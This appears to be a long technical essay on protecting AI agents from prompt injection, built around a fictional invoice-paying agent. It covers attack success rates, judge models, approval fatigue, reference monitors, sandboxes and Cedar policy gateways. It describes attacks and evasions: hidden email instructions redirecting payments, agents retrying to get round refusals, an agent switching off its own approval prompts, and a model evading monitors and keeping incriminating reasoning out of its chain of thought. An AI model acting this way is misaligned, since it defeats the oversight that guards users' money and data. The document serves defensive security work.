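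An agent may try to get round a refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting a set of runs just after its models had been refused. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs. It usually retried a similar command, but in 0.3% of cases it exploited gaps in a poorly configured Auto-review. Astra made no such attempts. Retrying can succeed when the judge is itself a model, because the judge might accept a new version of something it has just refused. No attacker was directing the agents in these tests, but an attacker who was could order more retries.

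Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces some of the user's approvals with automated review. Anthropic says this review catches about 83% of "overeager" behaviours before they take effect, so about one in six gets through. An overeager agent goes beyond what the user asked for without any attacker telling it to. The catch rate for injected instructions could be higher or lower, since they may look more suspicious than overeager behaviour, but an attacker can also word them to get past the review.

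How far an attacker can influence the judge depends partly on what the judge reads. If the judge for the accounts agent sees the supplier's email, the attacker can use hidden text in the email to argue directly to the judge that the new account is legitimate. Showing the judge only the employee's request and the proposed payment gives the attacker much less opportunity to persuade it. But then the judge can't compare the payment with the invoice, and it still reads the payee's name, which the attacker chose.

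Two models would be much safer than one if they failed independently. If each missed one attack in ten, only one in a hundred would get past both. But models with similar training may well be fooled by the same text, and in the worst case every attack that fools the agent also fools the second model. A company has to test the two models together to learn how much the second one adds, because their separate failure rates don't show how often both miss the same attack.

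Some monitors also read the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This could reveal that an agent is making a payment because an email told it to. Such monitoring may be getting less reliable, because OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information there. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI reports that Astra is generally less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions, which is reassuring about a model acting on its own. It is less reassuring about a takeover, because an attacker might ask for the same evasion.

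### What repetition does to a low rate

An attacker who fails once can usually send another email. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that k attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 4.7%, this gives 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. With p = 0.1%, it gives 9.5% after 100.

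Both values of p are real measurements. Anthropic reports about 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The 4.7% is for the older Opus 4.5. Narisetty and colleagues and VentureBeat say that test took place in coding environments, whereas The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks without limiting it to coding. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for two more models on Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark. VentureBeat also gives rates for Opus 4.6 when it operates a graphical interface without additional safeguards.

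| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63.0% at 100 | 38% at 10, 99% at 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | almost 100% at 200 |
| Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% at 100 | 9.5% at 100 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7.2% at 15 |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3.0% at 15 |

The table is mainly useful for comparisons within each row. Only the last two rows share a test, so the table doesn't show a steady trend from the first model to the last.

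Every measured value is lower than the formula predicts. For Opus 4.7, rounding might explain the difference, because a true rate of 0.05% would give about 5% after 100 attempts. Rounding can't explain the difference between the measured 63% and the predicted 99%. A more likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over test scenarios of unequal difficulty, and repeated attempts mostly fail in scenarios where the model is strong.

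A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose Opus 4.5 is immune in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt in the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success. The average success rate for one attempt is then 4.7%. The attacker succeeds in 34% of scenarios within 10 attempts and in 63% within 100, which includes nearly all the vulnerable ones. These figures are very close to the measured results, but they don't prove that the scenarios divide this way. Other mixtures would fit too, and an adaptive attacker's chances can improve from one attempt to the next.

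This is only partly good news for the accounts department, because the company usually can't tell whether its agent resembles one of the immune scenarios, where even a persistent attacker fails, or a vulnerable one, where such an attacker will almost certainly get through in the end. The average of 63% doesn't describe either case.

The gap also doesn't help against an attacker who doesn't mind which company pays. They can send one email to each of 10,000 agents. If the average success rate is 0.1%, the expected number of payments is ten, whether or not the attempts are independent.

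These rates vary too much between tests to be used to rank models. Gray Swan also ran a three-week public contest, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote up with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. Gray Swan reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). In the table above, Opus 4.5 has a single-attempt rate of 4.7%, and VentureBeat reports 0% for it in computer use with extended thinking.

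Results can differ even between tests that sound alike. Anthropic reports a 20.0% attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, while OpenAI reports 27.0% for its own selection of Gray Swan attacks. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from those two different reports, so they don't establish which model is safer. A company is better off asking for results on agents like its own. Haiku 5.5, for example, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness there was in operating graphical interfaces, which wouldn't matter much for an agent with only four tools and no screen.

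### Approval by the user

The employee who asked for the invoices to be paid knows what they intended, and no model can be sure of that, so it seems natural to let the employee decide what the agent may do. Claude Code began this way. It could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network.

Users approved about 93% of these requests, but careful users would also have approved most of them if most were harmless. Anthropic doesn't give the share of harmful requests that users approved, which would better show how careful they were. It does say that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, and that this *approval fatigue* appeared within weeks.

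The accounts department could easily end up the same way. Suppose an employee approves 60 payments each morning, and for months all of them are genuine. Checking each account number against the supplier register takes time and never finds anything, so the employee stops doing it. When a fraudulent payment arrives, it looks like the other 59, and the employee clicks "approve" out of habit. The log records that a person authorised it. This is arguably worse than having no approval step, since the company may have dropped other precautions because it believed someone was checking.

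One remedy is to ask the user for permission less often. Anthropic added a sandbox in which Claude Code could work without interruption, with no network access by default, and permission requests fell by 84%. Auto mode also reduces requests by handling the safer approvals itself, and researchers have simulated a limit on the number of requests. Users should pay more attention to each request when there are fewer, but whatever replaces their decision has to catch the harmful actions they are no longer asked about.

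Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This might be sensible when a mistake is reversible, but it wouldn't suit the accounts department, where the money may be gone by the time anyone notices. It also requires users who can recognise when an agent is going wrong. Anthropic assumes that Claude Code's users, who are mostly developers, can do this. It doesn't assume the same of the office workers who use its Cowork product, many of whom couldn't judge whether a shell command is safe.

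Even attentive and knowledgeable users depend on what they are shown. An approval request that the agent program builds from the tool call itself will at least show the real payee. If the model writes the description, an attacker who controls the model can have it describe the payment as routine. Gray Swan's contest counted an attack only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user, so a user who relied on the agent's own account would not have noticed any of the 8,648 successful attacks.

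There is a similar difference between a program that always stops for approval and a model that decides when to ask. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to get the user's consent, for example before a purchase. It tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. With the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. The policy had no visible effect on Astra's rate of data theft, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

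These gains are large for the weaker model, but they apply to an agent trying to follow the policy in a confusing situation. The model receives the policy as text, like any other rule. After a takeover, the model may never request the user's approval, so the user would have no chance to refuse.

### What these checks are worth

In December 2025 OpenAI said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", which Narisetty and colleagues quote as an admission by the industry. Anthropic's later results seem to challenge that claim. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios.

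That result is impressive, but it isn't a guarantee. Even if the scenarios were independent trials, a model with a true attack success rate of 2% would show no successful attacks about 7% of the time. No test can include attacks that nobody has invented yet, and on Gray Swan's benchmark, 2.0% of attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against the same model. When Anthropic published the 1.4% rate for its browser assistant, it called a rate of about 1% a meaningful risk and said that no browser agent is immune.

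These checks can reduce losses even though they guarantee nothing, so the evidence doesn't support the critics who dismiss them altogether. Suppose the accounts agent receives 1,000 fraudulent emails a year, each asking for 4,800. If 4.7% of them succeed, the company loses about 226,000. If 0.1% succeed, it loses 4,800, which many companies could absorb. The case for the checks is weaker when a single success does all the damage. Someone who wants to steal the whole customer database needs to get through only once, and a lower success rate mostly means they need more attempts.

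Developers have other reasons to keep these checks. A model can recognise problems that are hard to write down as fixed rules, such as a supplier who suddenly writes in a different style and demands immediate payment. Some harm involves no tool call. If a jailbroken chatbot explains how to commit a crime, a check on payments and outgoing emails won't stop it, so the model or a classifier has to catch it. A classifier can also be a small, fast model, so it is practical to run it on every tool result before the agent reads it, though this adds some delay.

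Anthropic adds that stricter limits on an agent's surroundings aren't always available. A coding agent may need access to a developer's files and network to be useful, so the model and its classifiers have to guard against what the sandbox can't block. But the company says protection in the model will never be 100% effective and can't be the only defense, because it affects only what an agent tends to do. An agent that holds bank credentials can still make a fraudulent payment, even if attackers rarely persuade it to.

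## What puts a check out of the attacker's reach

Suppose an attacker has taken over the accounts agent completely and can make it request any tool call. The company still keeps its money if something that the attacker can't influence refuses the payment. The argument for putting the check outside the agent has four premises:

1. The attacker may fully control what the model outputs.
2. Every harmful action must pass the check before it takes effect.
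3. Nothing the model outputs can change the check, its rules or the facts it relies on.
4. The rules refuse the action that the attacker wants.

Therefore, taking over the model does not give the attacker the action.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute has to be about whether they are true of a real system.

Premise 1 is a worst-case assumption and needs no proof, because the conclusion still holds if the attacker controls less. A payment that the rules forbid is blocked whether injections work 0.1% of the time or every time. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), which presents a policy language for agents, makes nearly the same assumption, since its monitor should block a forbidden call even when the agent deliberately proposes it. But the premise gives the attacker control of only the model's output, so the argument doesn't cover someone who steals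 the gateway administrator's password.

Whether premise 3 holds depends mostly on the gateway's design. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a gateway called ARM that runs in a separate process from the model, with policy rules that the agent can't modify. Premise 2 depends on how the gateway is deployed, because ARM checks every action only if it is the sole route between the agent and its tools.

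Premise 4 also has to be shown case by case, because a monitor can enforce only the requirements written into its policy, and those may not cover everything the company wants to forbid. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to send Alice the public parts of a private report. Their original policy required public content and Alice's address, so the agent could also send her unrelated public text. They added a rule that the text must come from the operation that removes private fields. The agent could still run that operation on an attacker's document and send her the result, until they added a rule that the input must come from the report.

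What counts as the attacker's action also needs a careful definition. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model reads untrusted content without obeying it. Roughly, the real agent has *relative integrity* if every action an attacker can make it take is one that some attacker could also make the reference agent take, given the same trusted inputs.

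Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If hidden text makes the agent send a second payment, the agent fails the test, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice. It also fails if the text makes it delete the email. But it passes if the text makes it change the payee to Mallory, because Mallory could have put her own name in the payee field and the reference agent would have paid her. An agent can therefore pass the test and still pay a false invoice. Dongol verified the proofs by machine, but they assume that the plan and the monitor are trustworthy, so they don't establish premise 3 for any real gateway.

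### The reference monitor

Premises 2 and 3 are much older than language models. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who would already be past the outer defences. An agent under an attacker's control is in a similar position because it has valid credentials and a job to do.

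Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed the reference monitor as the answer. It compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. He set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

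"Always invoked" is premise 2, and "tamper-proof" covers most of premise 3. The size limit makes it possible to check that those two requirements hold. Anderson didn't think that hiring people to attack a system could settle this, because their failure to break in wouldn't show that the system was secure. Likewise, an agent that withstands 6,000 malicious emails may still be insecure. A short program that compares a payee with a list can be read line by line, which nobody can usefully do with a language model.

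Anderson's example of a failure was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. He concluded that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements. This operating system and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Similarly, if a company lets a scheduled job pay invoices without going through the gateway, that job has to meet the same requirements as the gateway.

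Anderson was less pessimistic about systems whose users could only look things up. He thought even an ordinary machine might be adequate if those users couldn't write programs and every query went through the check. The accounts agent, with its four tools, is rather like one of those users. A coding agent with a shell is like the general programmer, whom Anderson thought the machines of his day couldn't contain.

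Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles, of which three bear directly on gateways:

- *Complete mediation* means checking every access for authority, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. It requires a reliable way to identify who made each request. It also makes remembered answers suspect, because a gateway that approved a supplier this morning may keep paying after someone removes the supplier from the register.
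- *Least privilege* means giving each program and user only the permissions the job requires. If the accounts agent can't pay more than 5,000 at a time, a mistake elsewhere in the rules costs less.
- *Fail-safe defaults* mean refusing access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permitted payees usually blocks a genuine payment, and someone complains. A mistake in a list of forbidden payees lets a payment through, and perhaps nobody notices.

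Saltzer and Schroeder also give a useful way to test premise 3. To find out whether a user, O'Hara, could ever read a file, they ask whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change the access rules, then whether O'Hara can change who may change those rules, and so on.

The accounts agent can send email, but it can't pay an unregistered account. Suppose it can't edit the supplier register either. If the clerk who maintains the register adds suppliers when the agent asks, an attacker can still use the agent to change a fact that the gateway relies on. The gateway would then approve the fraudulent payment while working as designed. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their monitor, which will use a wrong address if someone has compromised the directory that supplies it.

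### Location and influence

A *trust domain* is a set of machines, processes and credentials in which whoever controls one can change all the others. Moving a check to another server can put it in a different trust domain from the agent, but this doesn't make it immune to what the agent sends.

If a second model does the check on another server, code on the agent's machine can't alter it, but an attacker can still influence its answer if it reads the attacker's text. A convincing email can't change the result of a fixed rule, such as a comparison of two account numbers, but if the rule runs in the agent's own process, code running there can change or remove it.

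Arguments for gateways often treat these two weaknesses as one. *When Every File is an Attack Vector* (2026), published by Traefik, which sells gateways, argues that compromising an agent's runtime also compromises the controls inside it, and that a malicious file is one way to do this. This argument and Kodathala's similar objection apply to an agent that can run commands, but not to the accounts agent, which has four narrow tools.

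| Check | Can text alone defeat it? | What an attacker needs to disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system prompt | Yes | Text that the model follows |
| Second model on another server | Yes | Text that reaches the second model and persuades it |
| Approval by the user | Often | A misleading description, or a user who has stopped reading |
| Fixed rule in the agent program | Only if the agent's tools can change the program or its settings | Code running in the process, or write access to its files |
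| Gateway with fixed rules | No, if its rules and data are out of the agent's reach | The administrator's credentials, a software flaw, or control of data that the rules use |
| Gateway whose rules a model updates | Possibly | Text that persuades the model to widen the rules |
| Operating-system sandbox | Only if something outside it grants exceptions on request | A flaw in the kernel, or control of whatever grants exceptions |
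| Virtual machine | No, if nothing outside grants exceptions | A flaw in the software that runs it, or control of the host machine |

The table covers ways to disable a check. An attacker who can act without passing it doesn't need any of them.

Dongol describes a GitHub Copilot flaw that shows why influence matters even for a fixed rule. A comment in a source file contained instructions for Copilot's agent mode to turn off its own approval prompts and then run a command. Because the agent could turn off the prompts, the attacker didn't need to get the command approved.

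An attacker can also try to influence a check through a model that writes its rules. By default, the Progent gateway lets a model update the policy in response to what tools return. Fixed code still makes the final comparison, but the result depends on the quality of those rules. Narisetty and colleagues wrote injections meant to convince the model that a malicious call was a necessary step. On average, these did no better than ordinary injections, though the researchers caution that their attack may have been weak.

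A fixed check can also verify things that a model can't. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) points out that a model can't tell from a message's content whether a claim such as "the finance director has approved this" is genuine. A program outside the model can require a cryptographic signature. The paper's monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and in 1,350 sandbox trials it removed no file outside the permitted scope.

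Because these checks are deterministic, the results show that the software worked as intended, but not how it would perform against unfamiliar attacks. In 31 of 42 further confused-deputy trials, files within the permitted scope were still deleted. The signatures were sound, so premise 3 held, but premise 4 failed because the rules allowed the deletions.

### Two designs from Anthropic

Claude Code and the first version of Cowork both confine an agent, but only Claude Code has a way to grant exceptions. A privileged process outside its sandbox decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command. This is convenient when a developer needs a command that the sandbox would block. But Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command without the sandbox, so an attack may succeed even if the sandbox itself has no flaws.

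The original Cowork ran inside a full virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, file system and list of processes. The agent program ran there as an ordinary user. On the host, it could access only the workspace folder that the person had selected and Claude's settings folder. Credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms worked from outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would have kept working even if the agent had gained full control of the system inside.

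Nothing outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant the agent an exception, so an attacker had nobody to persuade. The person still chose which folders to share, but did so in advance rather than at the agent's request. A compromised agent could damage the files in those folders, and premise 4 would have to cover that damage.

This strictness had drawbacks. Security software on the host couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent program onto the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. It says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. That seems right for the code, but a flaw in the agent program may now matter more. Anthropic also moved local tool servers to the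 host, where the virtual machine doesn't restrict them, and left administrators to decide which ones to allow.

A check can also fail because it comes too late. Claude Code prompts users to confirm that they trust a project folder, but in the flaws described earlier it read the project's settings and acted on them before the prompt appeared. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, report that the same flaws could also expose the keys to the user's Anthropic account. INCIBE, a Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists one of the flaws with a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 in its database entry *CVE-2025-59536* (2025). The trust prompt was a reasonable check, but it wasn't always invoked, and Saltzer and Schroeder had said that complete mediation must include startup.

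Waiting for the user's answer fixed that problem, but a later flaw affected the facts the check relied on. According to Rapid7, a security firm, versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 used a file from the repository to determine whether the user had already trusted the folder, without validating the file's contents. A hostile repository could therefore make its folder appear trusted if the attacker knew something about the victim's machine or guessed correctly. The first flaw broke premise 2, and the second broke premise 3.

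### Agents compared with operating systems

Gaps like those in Anthropic's products are common. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that coding agents now do much of the work of an operating system without most of its protections. Ring 0 is the processor's most privileged level, normally reserved for the kernel. Agents manage files, processes and network connections, but by default they run whatever the model outputs with the user's full authority, whether the output follows the user's request or instructions on a stranger's web page.

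The researchers looked for agent equivalents of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found 11 close equivalents. Another 26 exist but depend on the model's cooperation or on a check that another route bypasses, 14 work differently, and 65 are missing. These totals are a rough guide, since 84 of the verdicts rest on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design, and an agent may not need every textbook mechanism.

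Their 13 experiments are more informative. They tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI in containers without internet access, all connected to the same OpenAI model. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls directly. These runs apply premise 1, because they show what the surrounding software blocks regardless of how the model behaves. In other runs, the real model chose its actions, usually five times per condition.

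Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but a shell command could still write there. In all five runs with the real model, it used the shell, four times after the file tool had blocked it. Premise 2 failed without an attacker, because the model used a route that the check didn't cover while trying to finish its task.

Several results concern premise 3. In a permissive mode called bypass, all three agents could write to their own settings files, though the researchers didn't test whether the programs adopted the changes. When the researchers added a false record to a saved conversation and resumed it, each program passed the record to the model as a user message in eight out of eight runs.

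The agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs, but a false date in a note had no effect in 30 runs because the model checked the system clock. If a company forbids payments before a certain date, its gateway should read its own clock rather than accept the time from the agent.

Li and colleagues also examined the models that review proposed actions in Claude Code and Codex. In all ten combinations tested, both products failed safe, blocking the action when a reviewer crashed, timed out or returned nonsense. But both reviewers read the text of the action they judge, and Codex's reviewer also reads tool output and the agent's own justification. Codex also stores the verdict in a file that the agent can write. The researchers found an opening for an attack but didn't show that one succeeds, because they didn't try to talk either reviewer into approving something harmful.

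They then graded 11 kinds of defence against Anderson's three requirements. Rules in the system prompt meet none of them and a host sandbox meets all three. They rated hooks, which are pieces of code that intercept tool calls, as fully tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. This rating seems generous, because Claude Code can load hooks from a settings file, and the experiments show agents writing to their own settings in some modes. Li and colleagues conclude that a check outside the model is necessary for reliable enforcement but not sufficient.

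### When a fixed rule lacks context

A rule that ignores a fraudster's story also ignores a legitimate explanation. Suppose a supplier really has changed banks and the employee knows it. The model may have this information from the conversation, but the gateway receives only an account number that isn't on the register.

*Kairos* (2026) develops this into a general objection. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where its data came from, which a monitor can only estimate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify beforehand. A monitor that must immediately allow or block each action will therefore block some legitimate work or allow some attacks. Tightening the rules to stop more attacks also blocks more legitimate work.

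*Kairos* proposes holding any action that affects the outside world and deciding later whether to allow it. The accounts gateway could queue payments until the agent has finished. If 12 invoices arrived this morning and 13 payments are waiting, something is wrong, even if each payment looks fine on its own. A monitor that can hold an action and release it later can enforce strictly more kinds of rule than one that can only allow an action or stop the run. Checking at the end may also take fewer resources when violations are rare.

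Holding actions works only if the agent can continue without their results. The agent can delay paying an invoice, but it can't delay asking a supplier a question if it needs the answer to finish. The gateway also has to report any refusal to the agent, which may otherwise email a supplier to confirm a payment that was never made. A delay helps only if better evidence of what the employee intended turns up in the meantime.

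A company can also use a model to supply the missing context, as long as the model can refuse payments but can't approve what the fixed rules forbid. ARM combines its layers of fixed rules this way. A call goes through only if every layer passes it, and a single denial ends the evaluation. If one layer were a model, an attacker who manipulated it would still have to get past the others. Claude Code's outer process carries more risk because manipulating it can remove a restriction. However, a model that can only refuse may block more legitimate payments, and it can't help a supplier who really has changed banks. Someone with authority over the register still has to confirm the new account, preferably without relying on information from the agent.

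## How a gateway decides on a tool call

The accounts agent has read the hijacked supplier's email and sent the gateway a request to pay a new account. The gateway decides using the tool call, the credential that came with it, and rules that someone in the company wrote beforehand. It doesn't have the email or the conversation that led to the request.

For example, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a product of Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets a company write rules and attach them to AgentCore Gateway, the service through which its agents reach their tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the product's release to 3 March 2026.

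### From request to verdict

A gateway that does the whole job goes through eight steps:

1. It authenticates the caller, which is the agent program that sent the request.
2. It identifies the user for whom the agent is working.
3. It matches the tool's name to the rules that mention it.
4. It tests the arguments, such as the payee and the amount.
5. It checks that the user or the agent hasn't exceeded a rate limit.
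6. It allows or refuses the call.
7. It logs the decision.
8. If it allowed the call, it adds the credential that the tool requires and passes the call on.

Products merge some of these steps or change their order. AWS's *Policy Overview* follows a refund through AgentCore, where one token can serve for both caller and user. This is a JSON Web Token, a signed set of statements about the user, such as a name and a role. The gateway combines the token with the MCP tool call to build an authorisation request. For the accounts agent, the request would look like this:

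| Part of the request | Where it comes from | Value for the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (who) | The user identifier in the token, with the other statements attached as tags | The employee, role "accounts" |
| Action (what) | The name of the tool | `pay_invoice` |
| Resource (where) | The gateway itself | The accounts department's gateway |
| Context (details) | The arguments of the tool call | Payee and amount |

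An attacker who has taken over the model can choose the tool, the payee and the amount. But the employee's identity and role come from the token, which the model doesn't write, so hidden text in an email can't give a clerk the finance director's role.

An ordinary rule can use very little information beyond what is in this table. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, it can refer only to the tool's inputs and what the gateway has established about the caller, though newer rules can also use the current time. If the agent program logs in through AWS's own identity system, the gateway gets an identifier for the caller but no tags. A company that gives the program one such identity for all its employees can't write a rule that treats one employee differently from another.

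AWS added per-user rate limits to its AgentCore gateway in August 2026 (AWS, *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*, 2026). These limits cap requests per minute, so they slow down an agent that is stuck in a loop or under attack.

For the last step, AWS's *Set up outbound authorization for your gateway* lists several ways for the gateway to identify itself to a tool. The gateway can use its own service role or a stored key, or it can exchange the employee's token for a narrower one that names both the employee and the agent, so that the bank's software can apply its own rules to both. With any of these, the agent program doesn't need a credential that works at the bank. For some targets, the gateway can instead forward the caller's token unchanged, which is riskier because the agent program then already holds a credential the target accepts.

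### The Cedar language

Companies write AgentCore's basic rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for deciding who may do what. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* divides each rule into an effect, a scope and a condition. The effect is either `permit` or `forbid`. The scope names the principal, action and resource to which the rule applies, and the condition adds tests after `when` or `unless`.

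Cedar combines the rules as follows:

1. If any `forbid` rule matches the request, the answer is deny.
2. Otherwise, if at least one `permit` rule matches, the answer is allow.
3. If no rule matches, the answer is deny.

The third line is Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, since a tool that nobody has written a rule for is unavailable. The first line lets a company add a prohibition without checking all its existing permissions. For example, if the accounts department is in a dispute with a supplier, one `forbid` rule for that supplier's account stops all payments to it, whatever the other rules permit. An `unless` clause on that rule could exempt some payments, but they would still need a matching `permit`.

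Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests, so evaluation always finishes and the same request always gets the same answer. The order of the rules doesn't affect the answer. These restrictions also make a set of rules much easier to analyse mathematically than rules written in a general programming language.

### A policy for the accounts agent

The company wants the agent to pay only listed suppliers, and only amounts below 10,000. In Cedar this could be:

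```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Accounts___pay_invoice",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<accounts gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "accounts" &&
  ["ACCT-1041", "ACCT-2260", "ACCT-3187"]
    .contains(context.input.payee) &&
  context.input.amount < 10000
};
```

The `&&` signs mean that every condition must hold. The list contains account numbers because a fraudster can change the account behind a supplier's name while the name stays the same.

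Now suppose that the hidden instructions in the email ask for 48,000, and the agent sends this request:

`{"name": "pay_invoice", "arguments": {"payee": "ACCT-9902", "amount": 48000}}`

The employee works in accounts, so the principal, action, resource and role all match. But the payee isn't on the list and the amount is too high, so the `permit` rule doesn't apply. No other rule applies either, so the gateway refuses the call. If the attacker tries again with 4,800, the amount passes but the payee still fails. A more persuasive email doesn't help, because the text of the email isn't part of the request.

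The next day the employee takes on a new stationery supplier and asks the agent to pay its first invoice, for 320. The gateway refuses this too, because the supplier's account, like the fraudster's, isn't on the list that Cedar checks.

An AgentCore rule can't look up the supplier register, so the company has to keep a copy of the list in the policy and add the new account to it, either by hand or with a program that updates the copy from the register. A program saves work, but then the agent must not be able to change the register.

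The policy also doesn't cover the agent's other tools. With this rule alone, the agent couldn't read email, so the company needs further `permit` rules for `read_email`, `lookup_supplier` and `send_email`. AgentCore hides tools from the agent if the rules would always refuse them, which avoids wasted attempts. An attacker could still name a hidden tool in an email, but the gateway would refuse the agent's call to it.

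Nor does the rule establish that anyone owes the money. If a listed supplier is the fraudster, a request for 9,900 passes every test.

### Drafting rules in plain language

An accounts manager may know which payments to allow but not how to write Cedar. AgentCore therefore lets administrators describe a rule in English and has a language model translate it into Cedar. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes two checks on the translation. AWS's software first compares the draft with a schema, a machine-readable description of the gateway's tools, to catch references to tools or arguments that don't exist. It then converts the rule into a mathematical formula and looks for logical faults, which the model can then correct.

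One of AWS's examples permits a refund only if the customer's tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum". No customer can meet that condition, and the policy's writer presumably meant "or". Another permits a discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100, which covers every order. The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In one example, adding a condition to an exception loosens the policy, although the change looks like a restriction. The condition narrows the exception, so the new version allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one refused.

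These checks find rules that nobody could have wanted, but they don't establish that a sensible-looking rule is the one the administrator intended. For example, AWS's documentation says refunds must be "limited to $500 or less", then implements this as `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. The rule doesn't contradict itself or permit everything, so a search for logical faults would not flag it. This mistake denies a customer one refund, but a similar mistake in the other direction could allow a payment that should have been refused.

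What gets checked and blocked also depends on settings. AWS's *Policy create and update* explains that saving a rule always triggers a schema check, but the search for overly permissive or ineffective rules runs only in a stricter mode. AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* advises customers to review generated rules and test them in log-only mode, where the gateway records what it would have decided without enforcing it. If a company forgets to switch to enforcement afterward, the rules won't block any tool calls.

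Another reason to read the drafts is that the model writing them also receives information about the gateway's tools. If that information includes descriptions written by outside tool operators, a malicious operator might be able to influence the rules meant to restrain its tool. A person who reads the finished rule has a good chance of noticing an extra permission.

### Rules about earlier calls

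Suppose the dishonest supplier is on the list and its email makes the agent pay 9,900 five times. Cedar judges each request separately and allows all five. In late July 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can depend on what the agent has already done. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes operators that test whether something has happened within a given period, count how often it happened, or keep a running total. Existing Cedar rules remain valid, and AgentCore supports both Cedar and Dogwood.

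The company could now cap the agent's payments at 20,000 a day, but the cap can fail if it counts only completed transfers. In an example that InfoQ takes from AWS, an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requested transfers refuses the third.

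A Dogwood rule can also require approval before an action. For example, the gateway could allow a payment above 10,000 only if an approval tool had returned "yes" for the same payee and amount within the past hour. This works if a person outside the conversation gives the approval. If the tool approves whatever the agent submits, an attacker can satisfy the rule by having the agent make one extra call to the approval tool.

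Dogwood has two drawbacks. Cedar's mathematical analysis doesn't work on conditions about history, so a company loses some of its ability to check rules in advance. The history covers only one session, and AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that the caller supplies the session's identifier. An attacker who controls only the model's output usually can't choose that identifier, but may not need to. If the agent program starts a new session for every email, five emails can each trigger a payment of 9,900 without any session exceeding the cap.

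### Signed messages and one user's rights

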